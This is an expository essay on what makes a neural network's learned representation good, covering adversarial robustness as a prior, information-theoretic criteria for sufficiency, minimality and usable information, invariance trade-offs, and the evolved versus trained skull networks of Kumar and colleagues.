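# What makes a learned representation good besides robustness, and which tasks reveal it

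## What is a learned representation, and why judge it by robustness?

A neural network that sorts photographs works in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next, and the last layer turns the list it receives into a guess such as "dog" or "cat". The list that reaches the last layer is the network's representation of the photograph. In symbols, an input $x$ of $d$ numbers becomes a vector $R(x)$ of $k$ numbers, where $k$ is usually far smaller than $d$. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, reduces a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, from about 150,000 numbers to 2,048. The last layer then computes a weighted sum of the 2,048 numbers for each class, and the network picks the class with the highest sum.

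Training adjusts millions of weights until the network's guesses come out right. The representation $R$ is whatever the earlier layers end up computing, and nobody specifies it by hand.

Much of a learned representation's value comes from reuse. Suppose a network has learned to name the animal in a photograph. A biologist has three hundred labelled pictures and wants to predict whether each animal is standing on grass or sand. That is too few pictures to train a large network from scratch, but she can keep the animal network fixed, run her pictures through it, and fit a small predictor from $R(x)$ to "grass" or "sand". This predictor is called a probe, and it is often just another weighted sum. Her question is a downstream task, meaning one the network was not originally trained to do, and using a representation for such a task is called transfer. Cianfarani, Zhao and colleagues define representation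 learning by its purpose of producing representations useful for downstream applications. The biologist's success depends on whether the representation retains information about the ground. If a dog on a beach and the same dog on a lawn have identical representations, no probe of any size can answer her question.

People often hope that $R(x)$ lists things a person would also notice about the picture, such as fur, stripes or four legs. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* that ordinary image networks fall far short of this, and that a training method developed mainly for security brings them closer.

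### Training against the worst small change

An ordinary classifier learns by minimising its average error. Write $\theta$ for the network's weights, $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution that supplies labelled examples $(x,y)$, and $\mathcal{L}_\theta(x,y)$ for the loss, a number that grows as the network's guess on $x$ departs from the correct label $y$. Standard training looks for

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}_\theta(x,y)\big].$$

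This objective concerns only the examples that $\mathcal{D}$ is likely to supply and sets no condition on nearby inputs, where the network can fail badly. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gets it wrong. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014) defines the attacker's problem as finding the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ for which $f(x+r)=l$, where $f$ is the classifier and $l$ is the class the attacker wants.

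Adversarial training answers this with a second objective, which defines a robust network:

$$\theta^*_{\text{robust}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The set $\Delta$ contains the changes the designer permits. For each training image, the inner maximisation searches $\Delta$ for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that worst version of the image, with the label $y$ held fixed.

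Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network in practice, so Engstrom and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. The search starts at a random point in $\Delta$, takes a step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, moves back to the edge of $\Delta$ if it has stepped outside, and repeats. They used seven steps of size 0.5. Their $\Delta$ was the set of changes whose $\ell_2$ length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is at most 3.0, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. This limit is small, since a change of length 3.0 spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels moves each value by less than 0.008, or about two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

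The networks were ResNet-50s, with and without adversarial training, and a standard VGG16, an older design, for comparison. The images came from ImageNet, which contains photographs in a thousand classes, and from Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of those classes into nine broad ones (dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab, insect). The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images and on images an attacker has changed by up to 3.0.

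| Dataset | Network | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | Standard VGG16 | 98.22% | 2.17% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Standard ResNet-50 | 98.01% | 4.74% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Robust ResNet-50 | 92.39% | 81.91% |
| ImageNet | Standard VGG16 | 73.36% | 0.35% |
| ImageNet | Standard ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| ImageNet | Robust ResNet-50 | 57.90% | 35.16% |

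The figures measured under attack are upper limits, because a better search might find harmful changes that this one missed. However, lengthening the search from 20 steps to 100 made little difference.

Robust training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images, by about 6 percentage points with nine broad classes and about 18 with a thousand narrow ones. The drop may be larger with narrow classes because telling similar classes apart depends on fine detail that robust training discards. Another possible reason is that the thousand-class problem is harder to train robustly, a difficulty that Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge. The accuracies alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

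### Robustness as a choice that people make

From a security perspective, the robust rows of the table show a defence with a drawback. Engstrom and colleagues instead treat adversarial robustness as a prior, meaning a preference for some solutions over others that the designer builds in before training. Image networks already contain priors of this sort. For example, convolutional layers apply the same small filter at every position in the picture, so the network doesn't have to learn that a cat in the left corner is still a cat in the right corner.

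They argue that many different sets of features would predict the labels well, and standard training does not constrain which of them a network uses. Some predictive patterns are invisible to people. The designer picks $\Delta$ to contain changes that people ignore. A network that does well on the robust objective must largely ignore them too, so it cannot rely on any pattern that such a change would flip. They conclude that the patterns it still relies on are more likely to be ones people use.

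The last step is weaker than the others, because two systems can ignore the same things and still rely on different things among the rest. Engstrom and colleagues claim only that shared invariances *encourage* shared features. Whether the features are in fact similar has to be tested, which is why most of their paper consists of experiments.

The $\ell_2$ ball seems to match only roughly what people ignore. Few viewers would care about brightening a whole photograph by 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale, yet the change has an $\ell_2$ length of about 19, more than six times the limit, so the training objective never includes it. A black speck three pixels in size on a white background has a length of exactly 3.0, which is within the limit, so the objective trains the network to give the same label with or without the speck. That is reasonable for the label "dog", but it would be a poor objective for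 a task in which the speck is a decimal point.

### Two images with one representation

The failure that Engstrom and colleagues set out to repair is easy to produce. Take two photographs, say $x_1$ of a dog and $x_2$ of a fish, and alter the first until its representation matches that of the second:

$$x_1' = x_1 + \arg\min_{\delta}\,\big\|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\big\|_2.$$

Gradient descent solves this easily on a standard network. The result $x_1'$ has nearly the same representation as the fish but still looks like the original dog.

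A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same or nearly the same representation. Some collisions are unavoidable, because a map from 150,000 numbers down to 2,048 has to send many images to nearly the same place. If only near-duplicates collide, the representation has lost little useful information. But if a picture of a dog collides with a picture of a fish, the loss affects much more than the original classifier, because a probe receives only $R(x)$. The probe will give the two pictures almost the same answer on almost any downstream task, unless its weights are large enough to amplify the tiny difference that remains.

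The main experiment runs the same minimisation on a robust network, where it is called inversion because it recovers a picture from a representation. The search ran for 10,000 steps with practically no limit on how much the image could change. On the robust ResNet-50, the resulting picture resembled the target whichever photograph the search started from, and also when it started from random noise. For example, matching the fish's representation produced something fish-like. On the standard ResNet-50, the result often still looked like the starting picture. Engstrom and colleagues report nearly identical results for the nine-class and the thousand-class networks.

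Earlier researchers had also recovered recognisable pictures from standard networks, but they added a rule about what natural images look like or trained a second network to do the reconstruction, neither of which the robust inversions used. Either addition makes it hard to know how much of the picture came from the representation.

Adversarial training forbids large effects from small changes, but the robust network's dog representation is hard to turn into the fish's even with changes well beyond the range covered in training. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by repeating the search with a cap on the $\ell_2$ distance between $x_1'$ and $x_1$, and then raising the cap. On the standard network, a small allowance was enough to come close to the target representation. The robust network's representation stayed well away from the target until the cap was much larger than 3.0, the radius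 used in training. Under a tight cap, where the match was poor, some salient features of the target still appeared in the picture.

Engstrom and colleagues inverted images from ImageNet classes outside the nine training groups, as well as structured random patterns, and the reconstructions again resembled the targets. These results are the most telling for reuse because training did not require the network to represent such inputs well. A network trained only to distinguish nine kinds of animal could in principle discard everything except the class, but this one kept much more information, which someone with a different task would want.

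The same property lets us blend two images, $x_1$ and $x_2$, by searching for an image whose representation matches the weighted average $\lambda R(x_1)+(1-\lambda)R(x_2)$. With the robust network, the resulting images changed plausibly from one picture to the other as $\lambda$ varied. With the standard network, they looked much like two photographs laid over each other, which is what averaging the pixels would give.

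Most of this evidence consists of sample pictures, so readers must judge for themselves whether a reconstruction resembles its target. The main exception is the capped search, which measures distances. The contrast between the two kinds of network is stark enough that human raters in a formal study would probably see it too, but we can't determine from the pictures how much of a target survives or which details are lost.

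### Looking at one coordinate at a time

Inversion tests the whole vector, but researchers can also use feature visualisation to study what a single coordinate $R(x)_i$ responds to. They start from some image $x_0$ and change it by gradient ascent to make that coordinate as large as possible.

On standard networks this is easy to do but uninformative, because the coordinate grows while the picture barely changes or fills with patterns that mean nothing to a viewer. Researchers therefore regularise the search by shifting the image at random between steps, restricting it to natural-looking pictures, or smoothing the gradients. This improves the pictures but makes it unclear how much of the improvement comes from the network and how much from the regulariser. Even then, the coordinates may be hard to interpret. Engstrom and colleagues quote an earlier study of the representation layer of GoogLeNet,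 another image network, which found that its neurons "do not seem to correspond to particularly meaningful semantic ideas".

On the robust network, maximising a coordinate with no regulariser produced recognisable features. A given coordinate produced the same sort of feature from different starting images, including random noise. The feature also appeared in the test photographs where that coordinate was highest, which links the generated images to the coordinate's behaviour on real ones. Engstrom and colleagues also used this method to add stripes or red limbs to animals in photographs. They stopped the search once the chosen coordinate exceeded all the others, early enough to avoid destroying the rest of the image.

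### Similar pictures and similar meanings

In 2019, Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, found these results interesting and separated two claims that the phrase "human-like representation" combines.

The first claim is that images with similar representations look similar to people. Shah thinks most of the evidence supports it, and he points out that it did not have to be true. Adversarial training asks that a small change in pixels make little difference. Inversion tests the converse, that a small difference in representation means a small difference in the picture, and the one does not follow from the other. A representation that recorded only "dog" or "fish" could be stable and accurate, and every dog would collide with every other dog. In Shah's own terms, each feature might have answered to two or more separate clusters of unrelated inputs.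 That the converse seems to come for free is the real discovery. (Shah states it in terms of pixels at one point, which is a little too strong. The reconstructions share the high-level look of their targets and do not match them exactly.)

Shah was less convinced by the second claim, that the features mean what human concepts mean. As he understood it, turning up the "stripes" feature on a picture of an animal puts stripes on the animal and leaves the background alone, as if the feature stood for something like a striped coat. When he tried this in the interactive demonstration, much of the background seemed to get stripes too, which would fit a coordinate that responds to stripy texture anywhere in the picture. One person's trial is thin evidence, though the pictures used to support the claim are much the same kind of evidence. His trial still shows how a feature can be easy to recognise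 and yet differ from the concept it is named after.

Shah also offered a partial explanation for the clean visualisations. Shifting the image during the search is a standard regulariser that favours features that survive small changes. A network trained to withstand small changes may therefore have some of that regularisation built in. He was still struck that the robust network needed none of the other usual techniques, although he thought its pictures looked worse than those in other papers.

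Even if the first claim is entirely correct, it covers a narrow range of tests. The experiments used one main architecture and two versions of one image collection, and nearly all of them test whether pictures look right to people. None of them fits a probe to a new task, as the biologist would. What properties besides adversarial robustness should a representation have, and which tasks would show that they are missing?

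People had asked for more before 2019. In November 2015 Sotala, in *[link] New essay summarizing some of my latest thoughts on AI safety* (2015), shared an essay on the forum LessWrong, and in the discussion underneath a commenter doubted that neural networks learn "natural" representations of the world, citing two papers on adversarial examples. Asked to say what "natural" meant, the commenter declined to define it and listed four properties that a natural representation should have:

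1. good performance on other datasets in the same domain;
2. "good transference to novel domains";
3. robustness to changes in the image that nobody can see;
4. "canonicality", meaning that performance should suffer if a random invertible linear transformation scrambles the features.

The robust networks of 2019 partly satisfy the third item because their training objective requires it. Their inversions of unfamiliar classes hint at the second, but reconstructing a recognisable picture of an unfamiliar object is different from answering a question about it, so later researchers had to measure transfer directly. The fourth concerns how the features are arranged inside the vector, and other participants in the thread disputed whether it is needed.

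One participant in the discussion could not see how the third item would apply to a language model, since it is hard to change even one letter of a text imperceptibly. Another suggested that networks take unnatural shortcuts because they are trained on narrow tasks, whereas people divide the world into objects for a much more general purpose. If so, representations should become more natural as training tasks broaden towards answering questions or describing whole scenes. In one example of a shortcut from the thread, a photo service labelled an unaltered picture of a leopard-print sofa as a leopard. A test that permits only imperceptible changes to correctly labelled photographs might miss this error, but a dataset with enough patterned furniture would reveal it.

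The list does not specify which datasets or domains should count, and that choice can change whether a representation is judged good. For example, a representation that ignores three-pixel specks may be excellent for recognizing dogs but useless for reading prices, where a speck could be a decimal point.

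## What must a representation retain, and how easily must it yield it?

The biologist can use a probe to answer the question about grass and sand only if the representation retains the information needed. Information theory makes this requirement precise.

The entropy $H(Y)$ of a label $Y$ is the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the input. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and nine equally common animal classes have $\log_2 9$, or about 3.17 bits. The conditional entropy $H(Y\mid Z)$ is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows $Z$, and the mutual information is the difference:

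$$I(Y;Z)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid Z).$$

*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) defines a representation $Z=R(X)$ as sufficient for the task $Y$ when $I(Z;Y)=I(X;Y)$, meaning that $Z$ has as much mutual information with the label $Y$ as the input $X$ does. $Z$ cannot have more, because no computation on $X$ can add information about $Y$ (the data processing inequality).

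But sufficiency is too easy to achieve. The raw input, $R(x)=x$, and any reversible scrambling of it are sufficient for every task because they lose no information. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a PNG file, which stores a picture without loss. A linear classifier given the compressed bits would probably do worse than one given the pixels.

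They also tested the point on networks that are reversible by construction. The input was the top half of a handwritten digit, and a linear classifier on the pixels identified the digit about 85% of the time. Accuracy rose above that baseline when they trained a reversible network on a popular self-supervised objective, and fell well below it when they trained the same architecture to make the digit as hard as possible for a linear classifier to identify. Mutual information between the input and the representation was at its maximum before training and stayed there, because reversible networks lose no information. Yet the first objective was supposed to work by maximising mutual information.

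### Information that a given probe can use

Mutual information leaves out the person who has to fit a probe. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put that person's limits into the definition. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of predictors that the person is able to use, for instance all linear classifiers. A predictor $f$ takes an input $x$ and returns a probability for each label, and $f[x](y)$ is the probability it gives to the correct one. The uncertainty that remains for this person is the average loss of the best predictor in the set:

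$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big].$$

A predictor that gives the correct label a probability of 1 has a loss of 0 bits, and one that gives it a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit. Write $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing)$ for the best loss without any input. The usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the improvement that the input makes possible:

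$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. To judge a representation, we replace $X$ with $R(X)$. The result measures accessibility, meaning how easily a limited probe can extract the answer. It assumes there is enough data to find the best probe in $\mathcal{V}$. Separate measures cover how much data that takes.

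Computation can raise $\mathcal{V}$-information because a limited probe cannot do every computation itself. Suppose we apply a function $t$ to the input before the probe receives it. This gains nothing if predictors are unlimited, since they could compute $t$ themselves. With a limited set $\mathcal{V}$, "compute $t$, then apply $f$" may lie outside $\mathcal{V}$ even though $f$ lies inside it. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with the message's topic. A language-processing program can find the topic in the plain text but gets almost nothing from the encrypted version, so decryption creates usable information.

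A neural network's layers can do the same for a photograph. In *M40*, a set of university lecture notes, Rudzicz trains a small network on 5,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. A linear classifier labels 28% of the test photographs correctly from their 3,072 pixel values, and 55% from 256 features that the network computes from those pixels. The network was trained on the same labels that the classifier predicts, so the gain doesn't show whether the features would help with other tasks. Processing can also lower accuracy. In another exercise, a linear classifier's accuracy on digit images falls from 98.1% to 95.2% when a standard method compresses each image from 64 numbers to 32.

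### A bit that a linear probe cannot use

The smallest example of the gap between the two measures uses two bits. Let $a$ and $b$ be independent fair bits, and let the label $y$ be $a$ XOR $b$, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The representation is the pair $(a,b)$. The label has an entropy of 1 bit and the pair determines it, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit.

A logistic probe computes a score $s=w_1a+w_2b+c$ and gives $y=1$ the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Its loss is $\ell(s)=\log_2(1+e^{s})$ when $y=0$ and $\ell(-s)$ when $y=1$. The four possible pairs are equally likely, so the average loss is

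$$\tfrac14\big[\ell(c)+\ell(c+w_1+w_2)+\ell(-c-w_1)+\ell(-c-w_2)\big].$$

The four arguments add up to zero for any choice of weights. Since $\ell$ is convex, the average of its four values is at least its value at the average argument, $\ell(0)=1$ bit. Setting every weight to zero achieves this minimum. The best logistic probe therefore assigns probability 1/2 to each label whatever the input, and the usable information is $1-1=0$ bits.

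Adding the product $ab$ as a third feature makes the full bit usable. The label equals $a+b-2ab$, so the probe can use the score $s=K(a+b-2ab-\tfrac12)$, which is $K/2$ when $y=1$ and $-K/2$ when $y=0$. The loss is then $\log_2(1+e^{-K/2})$, which falls towards zero as $K$ grows. The mutual information is still 1 bit, because $ab$ is a function of $a$ and $b$.

The zero depends partly on the choice of metric. A linear rule that answers 1 whenever $a+b$ exceeds one half is right on three of the four pairs, so the original representation would score above chance on accuracy. Its usable information is still zero under logarithmic loss, which heavily penalizes the rule's one wrong answer because that answer is confident. XOR is an extreme case of a common situation. As *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) puts it, a representation that encodes a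 label in a highly nonlinear form can have high total information about it and low usable information.

### Leaving things out

A representation that keeps too much can cause problems when labelled data are scarce. With three hundred labelled pictures, each represented by 2,048 numbers, the biologist can usually find a linear probe that fits them all perfectly, but many such probes will rely on incidental details such as lighting or camera angle. A representation without those details gives the probe fewer misleading patterns to fit.

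Achille and Soatto call a representation minimal if, among all the sufficient ones, it has the least mutual information with the input. They define a nuisance as any variable $N$ that affects the input but is independent of the label, and they call a representation invariant to $N$ when $I(Z;N)=0$. Minimality and invariance turn out to be closely related. Because $Z$ is computed from $X$ alone, and because $N$ and $Y$ are independent,

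$$I(Z;X)\;\ge\; I(Z;(Y,N))\;=\;I(Z;N)+I(Z;Y\mid N)\;\ge\; I(Z;N)+I(Z;Y).$$

For a sufficient representation $I(Z;Y)=I(X;Y)$, and rearranging gives

$$I(Z;N)\;\le\; I(Z;X)-I(X;Y).$$

Suppose the label is one of nine equally common animals and the picture determines which one. A sufficient representation must hold the $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits that identify the animal, so if it holds 10 bits about the picture, it can hold at most $10-3.17=6.83$ bits about any nuisance. If it holds only 3.17 bits, it holds nothing about any nuisance. Achille and Soatto also show that when the input determines the label, some nuisance reaches this limit, so a sufficient representation is invariant to all nuisances exactly when it is minimal.

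*Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (Dubois, Kiela and colleagues, 2020) adapts sufficiency and minimality to a limited family of probes, $\mathcal{V}$. In this version, a representation is sufficient if some probe in $\mathcal{V}$ can predict the labels as well as any representation would allow, and minimal if no probe in $\mathcal{V}$ can tell apart two examples with the same label. If both hold and the input determines the label, every probe in $\mathcal{V}$ that fits the training data as well as possible also achieves the best possible loss on new data. Across 562 networks, those closer to this kind of minimality tended to have a smaller gap between training and test performance.

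The grass behind the dogs is an awkward case for these definitions. Grass appears more often in pictures of dogs than in pictures of fish, so it carries information about the label and is not a nuisance. In *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, Wang and Jordan (2024) instead use a causal definition, in which a feature is non-spurious to the extent that adding it to a picture would cause the label. Adding a dog's face makes "dog" correct, while adding grass does not. They also define efficiency, which rules out redundant features, such as "four legs" in a representation that already records the face.

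All of these definitions refer to a particular label, and the biologist's label is the ground. A perfectly minimal representation for naming animals would be useless to her. The robust nine-class network that Engstrom and colleagues inverted was far from minimal, which is why its reconstructions showed much more than the class.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, measured the conflict directly. In contrastive learning, a network sees two altered copies of each picture and learns to give them similar representations, while keeping those of different pictures apart. The designer chooses the alterations, or augmentations, and with them the invariances. Xiao and colleagues trained one network with a standard set of augmentations and another with random quarter turns added. They then fitted linear probes for two tasks:

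| Training | Which way up is the picture? (4 answers) | Which object is it? (100 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentations | 61.1% | 81.0% |
| Quarter turns added | 43.3% | 79.4% |
| Quarter turns added, separate output spaces | 65.2% | 80.2% |

Guessing would give 25% on the first task, so the added training removed about half of the probe's advantage over chance. Training only encourages invariance, so the invariance was incomplete. The network in the last row has several output spaces, each of which can vary with one augmentation but is invariant to the others, so the layers below must keep enough information for all of them. This network was more accurate than the standard one on orientation and recovered half of the accuracy lost on objects.

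The same trade-off affects colour. According to *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning* (2022), random colour changes during training help with most ImageNet categories but harm the representation of flowers, while rotation has the opposite effect. *Feature Dropout* (2022) notes that designers who wanted complete invariance to colour could convert every picture to grey, but they generally don't, because tasks such as identifying birds need colour.

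### Why no lossy representation serves every task

One might hope for a representation that discards only what no task could ever need. A short argument rules this out. Suppose that $R$ merges two different inputs, so that $R(x_1)=R(x_2)$. Consider the task whose label is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for everything else, and test it on $x_1$ and $x_2$ equally often. For every probe $f$, of any size,

$$f(R(x_1))=f(R(x_2)),$$

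so $f$ gives the same answer twice and is wrong half of the time, which is no better than guessing. Any representation that merges even one pair of inputs therefore fails some task.

A ResNet-50 reduces a photograph of about 1.2 million bits to a representation of about 65,000 bits, counting 8 bits per colour value in the photograph and 32 bits per number in the representation. There are therefore far more possible photographs than possible representations, so some different photographs must share a representation.

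The task in the proof is artificial. Nobody needs to tell apart two photographs that differ in one pixel of sky, but the proof treats them like any other pair. "Good for all tasks" is therefore not a useful standard until we restrict the tasks, either by excluding some or by weighting them by how likely they are to come up.

### Every task that respects an invariance

Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations*, took the first course and worked out what an ideal representation would then look like. The designer declares certain inputs interchangeable, such as a photograph and a cropped copy of it. This sorts all inputs into $C$ groups, and a task is admissible if it gives every member of a group the same label. There are usually more groups than labels, so some groups share a label. If the groups are triangles,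 squares and circles, the task "does it have corners?" is admissible and gives triangles and squares the same label.

An ideal encoder, in their sense, has to meet two standards. For every admissible task, some linear probe must make no errors. Among the encoders that achieve this, it must also have the lowest worst-case expected error when the probe has only $n$ training examples, for every $n$. The worst case ranges over the admissible tasks and over all the probes that fit the examples equally well. Their main theorem is that an encoder is ideal for linear probes if and only if three conditions hold:

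1. a linear probe can predict which group an input belongs to;
2. interchangeable inputs have identical representations;
3. the representations span at least $C-1$ dimensions.

The third condition is less obvious than the others, and the XOR example is its smallest interesting case. Four groups, which Dubois and colleagues call cats, dogs, oranges and lemons, sit at the corners of a square, with cats diagonally opposite oranges. A linear probe can identify each group, because a straight line can cut off any one corner. But separating cats and oranges from dogs and lemons is an admissible task, and no straight line can do it. A third dimension makes the separation possible by lifting one corner out of the plane, as the feature $ab$ did.

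A linear probe on $C-1$ dimensions has $C-1$ weights and a constant, so it has $C$ adjustable numbers, enough to give each of the $C$ groups whatever score the task requires. The dimensions have to be counted from one of the points, not from the origin. A square whose plane doesn't pass through the origin spans three dimensions counted from the origin but only two counted from a corner, and a linear probe still can't compute XOR on it.

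A ResNet-50's representation has 2,048 numbers, so the theorem's limit is 2,049 groups. Realistic invariances leave far more groups than that, so no such network can satisfy the theorem. Dubois and colleagues therefore tried larger representations. Widening one from 512 to 2,048 numbers raised linear-probe accuracy on a small version of ImageNet from 45.8% to 47.6% with one training method and from 45.5% to 47.9% with another. The gain was smaller when the probe was a small neural network. This fits the theory, in which stronger probes need fewer dimensions and a probe that could compute anything would need only one.

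The second condition reduces the need for data. With exact invariance, one labelled example settles the answer for its whole group, so the probe can err only on groups absent from its training set. If the groups are equally common, the worst expected error after $n$ examples is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)^{n}.$$

With 1,000 examples, this comes to about 37% for 1,000 groups and 90% for 10,000. Coarser groups reduce the number of labels needed for learning, but they leave fewer admissible tasks. If a designer groups together inputs that differ only in colour, each label covers more inputs, but the designer gives up tasks that depend on colour.

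Adversarial robustness does not fit this scheme exactly. If every change of $\ell_2$ length up to 3.0 left the representation unchanged, a dog and a fish would have to share a representation, because a long chain of such changes leads from one to the other. Robust training can only limit how much a small change alters the representation. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge a similar rigidity in their theory, where an augmentation either preserves the labels or doesn't. They also point out that only some of the admissible tasks are meaningful. Few people need to group cats with oranges, for example. The best representation for the meaningful tasks alone would be different, possibly with far fewer dimensions.

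### What an earlier list asked for

Much of this formalizes goals the field already had. In the widely read review *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) asked what makes one representation better than another and answered with ten general assumptions about the world that a good representation could exploit. Several concern the factors behind the data, such as the lighting, shape and material in a photograph. They assume that these factors form a hierarchy, that different tasks share them, that only a few matter for any one input, and that they depend on each other in simple ways. They also assume that real inputs lie near surfaces of much lower dimension than the space of all possible inputs, that different categories lie on separate surfaces, and that the category usually stays the same from one moment to the next. They also wanted representations to be expressive,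 abstract and disentangled, meaning that separate parts encode separate factors.

Some of these items correspond to the definitions above, though the match is rarely perfect:

| What the review asked for | A formal version |
|---|---|
| Similar inputs lead to similar outputs | A limit on the worst-case loss within a fixed distance, as in adversarial training |
| Invariance to uninformative changes | No mutual information with any nuisance (Achille and Soatto) |
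| Simple, typically linear, dependencies | High usable information for linear probes (Xu and colleagues) |
| Factors shared across tasks | Tasks that depend only on an input's group (Dubois and colleagues) |
| Disentangled factors | Statistically independent parts (Achille and Soatto), or parts whose features do not cause one another (Wang and Jordan) |

The review itself describes training penalties for two further items, sparsity and slow change. The first penalises features for reacting strongly to small changes in the input, and the second penalises differences between successive representations.

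Expressiveness can also be defined exactly, and it conflicts with accessibility. Bengio and colleagues measure it by how many different inputs a representation of a given size can distinguish. Sorting inputs into 20 clusters distinguishes 20 kinds, while 20 independent yes-or-no features distinguish $2^{20}$, or about a million. This difference is their main argument for spreading information over many features. But a linear probe on 20 dimensions can solve every possible task for at most 21 kinds. With more kinds than that, some tasks are beyond a linear probe, as XOR was, even though the representation contains the information.

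Bengio and colleagues anticipated in their review the trouble with invariance to rotation and colour. Designers often find it hard to know in advance which variations will matter, and they may intend one set of features for several tasks with different needs. Bengio and colleagues therefore recommended disentangling as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as is practical. Each probe could then use only the factors its task requires.

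## Does internal structure matter when the outputs are right?

Disentanglement concerns how a network arranges information internally. Two networks can give the same output for every input and still work very differently inside. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that such differences matter. Their main evidence is a pair of small networks that draw the same skull.

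### Two networks that draw one skull

Each network takes a pixel's coordinates $x$ and $y$ and its distance $d$ from the centre, and returns a colour. Running the network at every position produces a picture. Positions are the only inputs, so the picture shows everything the network can do. We can also draw a picture for a hidden neuron by shading each position according to how strongly the neuron responds there. Nobody can do this for every input to a network that takes photographs or text, because there are far too many.

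The first skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the parents' networks to make offspring, sometimes adding neurons or connections. The site set no target picture, so visitors chose whatever interested them. Left-right symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry well before anything that looked like a skull.

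For the second skull, Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained the same architecture from random weights, using gradient descent, to reproduce the skull's colour at every position. The two pictures look identical.

The two networks' hidden neurons look nothing alike. In the evolved network, symmetric patterns appear in the early layers and persist, and some neurons trace the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose or the mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patterns, and symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers.

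Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, varying one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and varying another made the skull wink. In the trained network, every weight they varied distorted the picture in ways that meant nothing to a viewer. The team chose the published examples to show both networks at their best, and released the full set for readers to check.

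They call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. Fractured means that the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, as when it draws the two halves of the skull separately. Entangled means that mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other. For example, changing the hair colour in a picture might also change the leaves in the background. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism for each concept and keeps independent mechanisms apart. Both terms describe the whole network, not just the vector $R(x)$ that a probe receives.

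To check whether the trained network had tidy features spread across many neurons, Kumar and colleagues viewed the activations along other axes and changed the weights in random directions. Only the evolved skull varied in meaningful ways. They found the same contrast for two other Picbreeder pictures. Trained networks with a more standard activation function were also fractured.

The result is less surprising given how Picbreeder works. Its algorithm changed weights at random, and people kept the networks whose offspring they liked, so a network whose images degraded badly when its weights changed would have left few descendants. Gradient descent involved no such selection, so varying the weights repeats a condition that shaped only the Picbreeder network, much as an adversarial attack repeats the conditions of robust training. The comparison still shows that a unified solution exists and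 that training a network to match its outputs does not necessarily find it.

### Predictions and replies

Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to harm generalisation, creativity and continual learning. Where training examples are sparse, a network has to extend a general rule to new cases, and it may fail if it has learned the rule only in fragments. Creative work has to vary a thing while preserving its regularities, such as the symmetry of a face. Continual learning adjusts the weights repeatedly as new material arrives, but if a network does arithmetic one way in calculus and another way in physics, improving the first leaves the second unchanged.

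The skulls are mostly evidence about creativity, because changing a weight in the evolved network produces new skulls. They cannot test generalisation, because training covered every pixel position in the picture. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) is about continual learning. Its title states its conclusion, with "catastrophic forgetting" meaning the loss of old abilities when a network trains on something new, though the evidence again comes from Picbreeder's small drawing networks.

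Other researchers have asked what causes the fracture. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent finds well-organised solutions in networks of this kind, but only within a narrow range of depth and connectivity. So gradient descent alone does not cause the fracture. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's human visitors with models that process both images and text. When the researchers varied the weights of a skull network bred this way, the picture changed fairly smoothly and usually remained a skull. Its hidden neurons were less fractured than those of the trained network, but they did not separate features such as an opening mouth.

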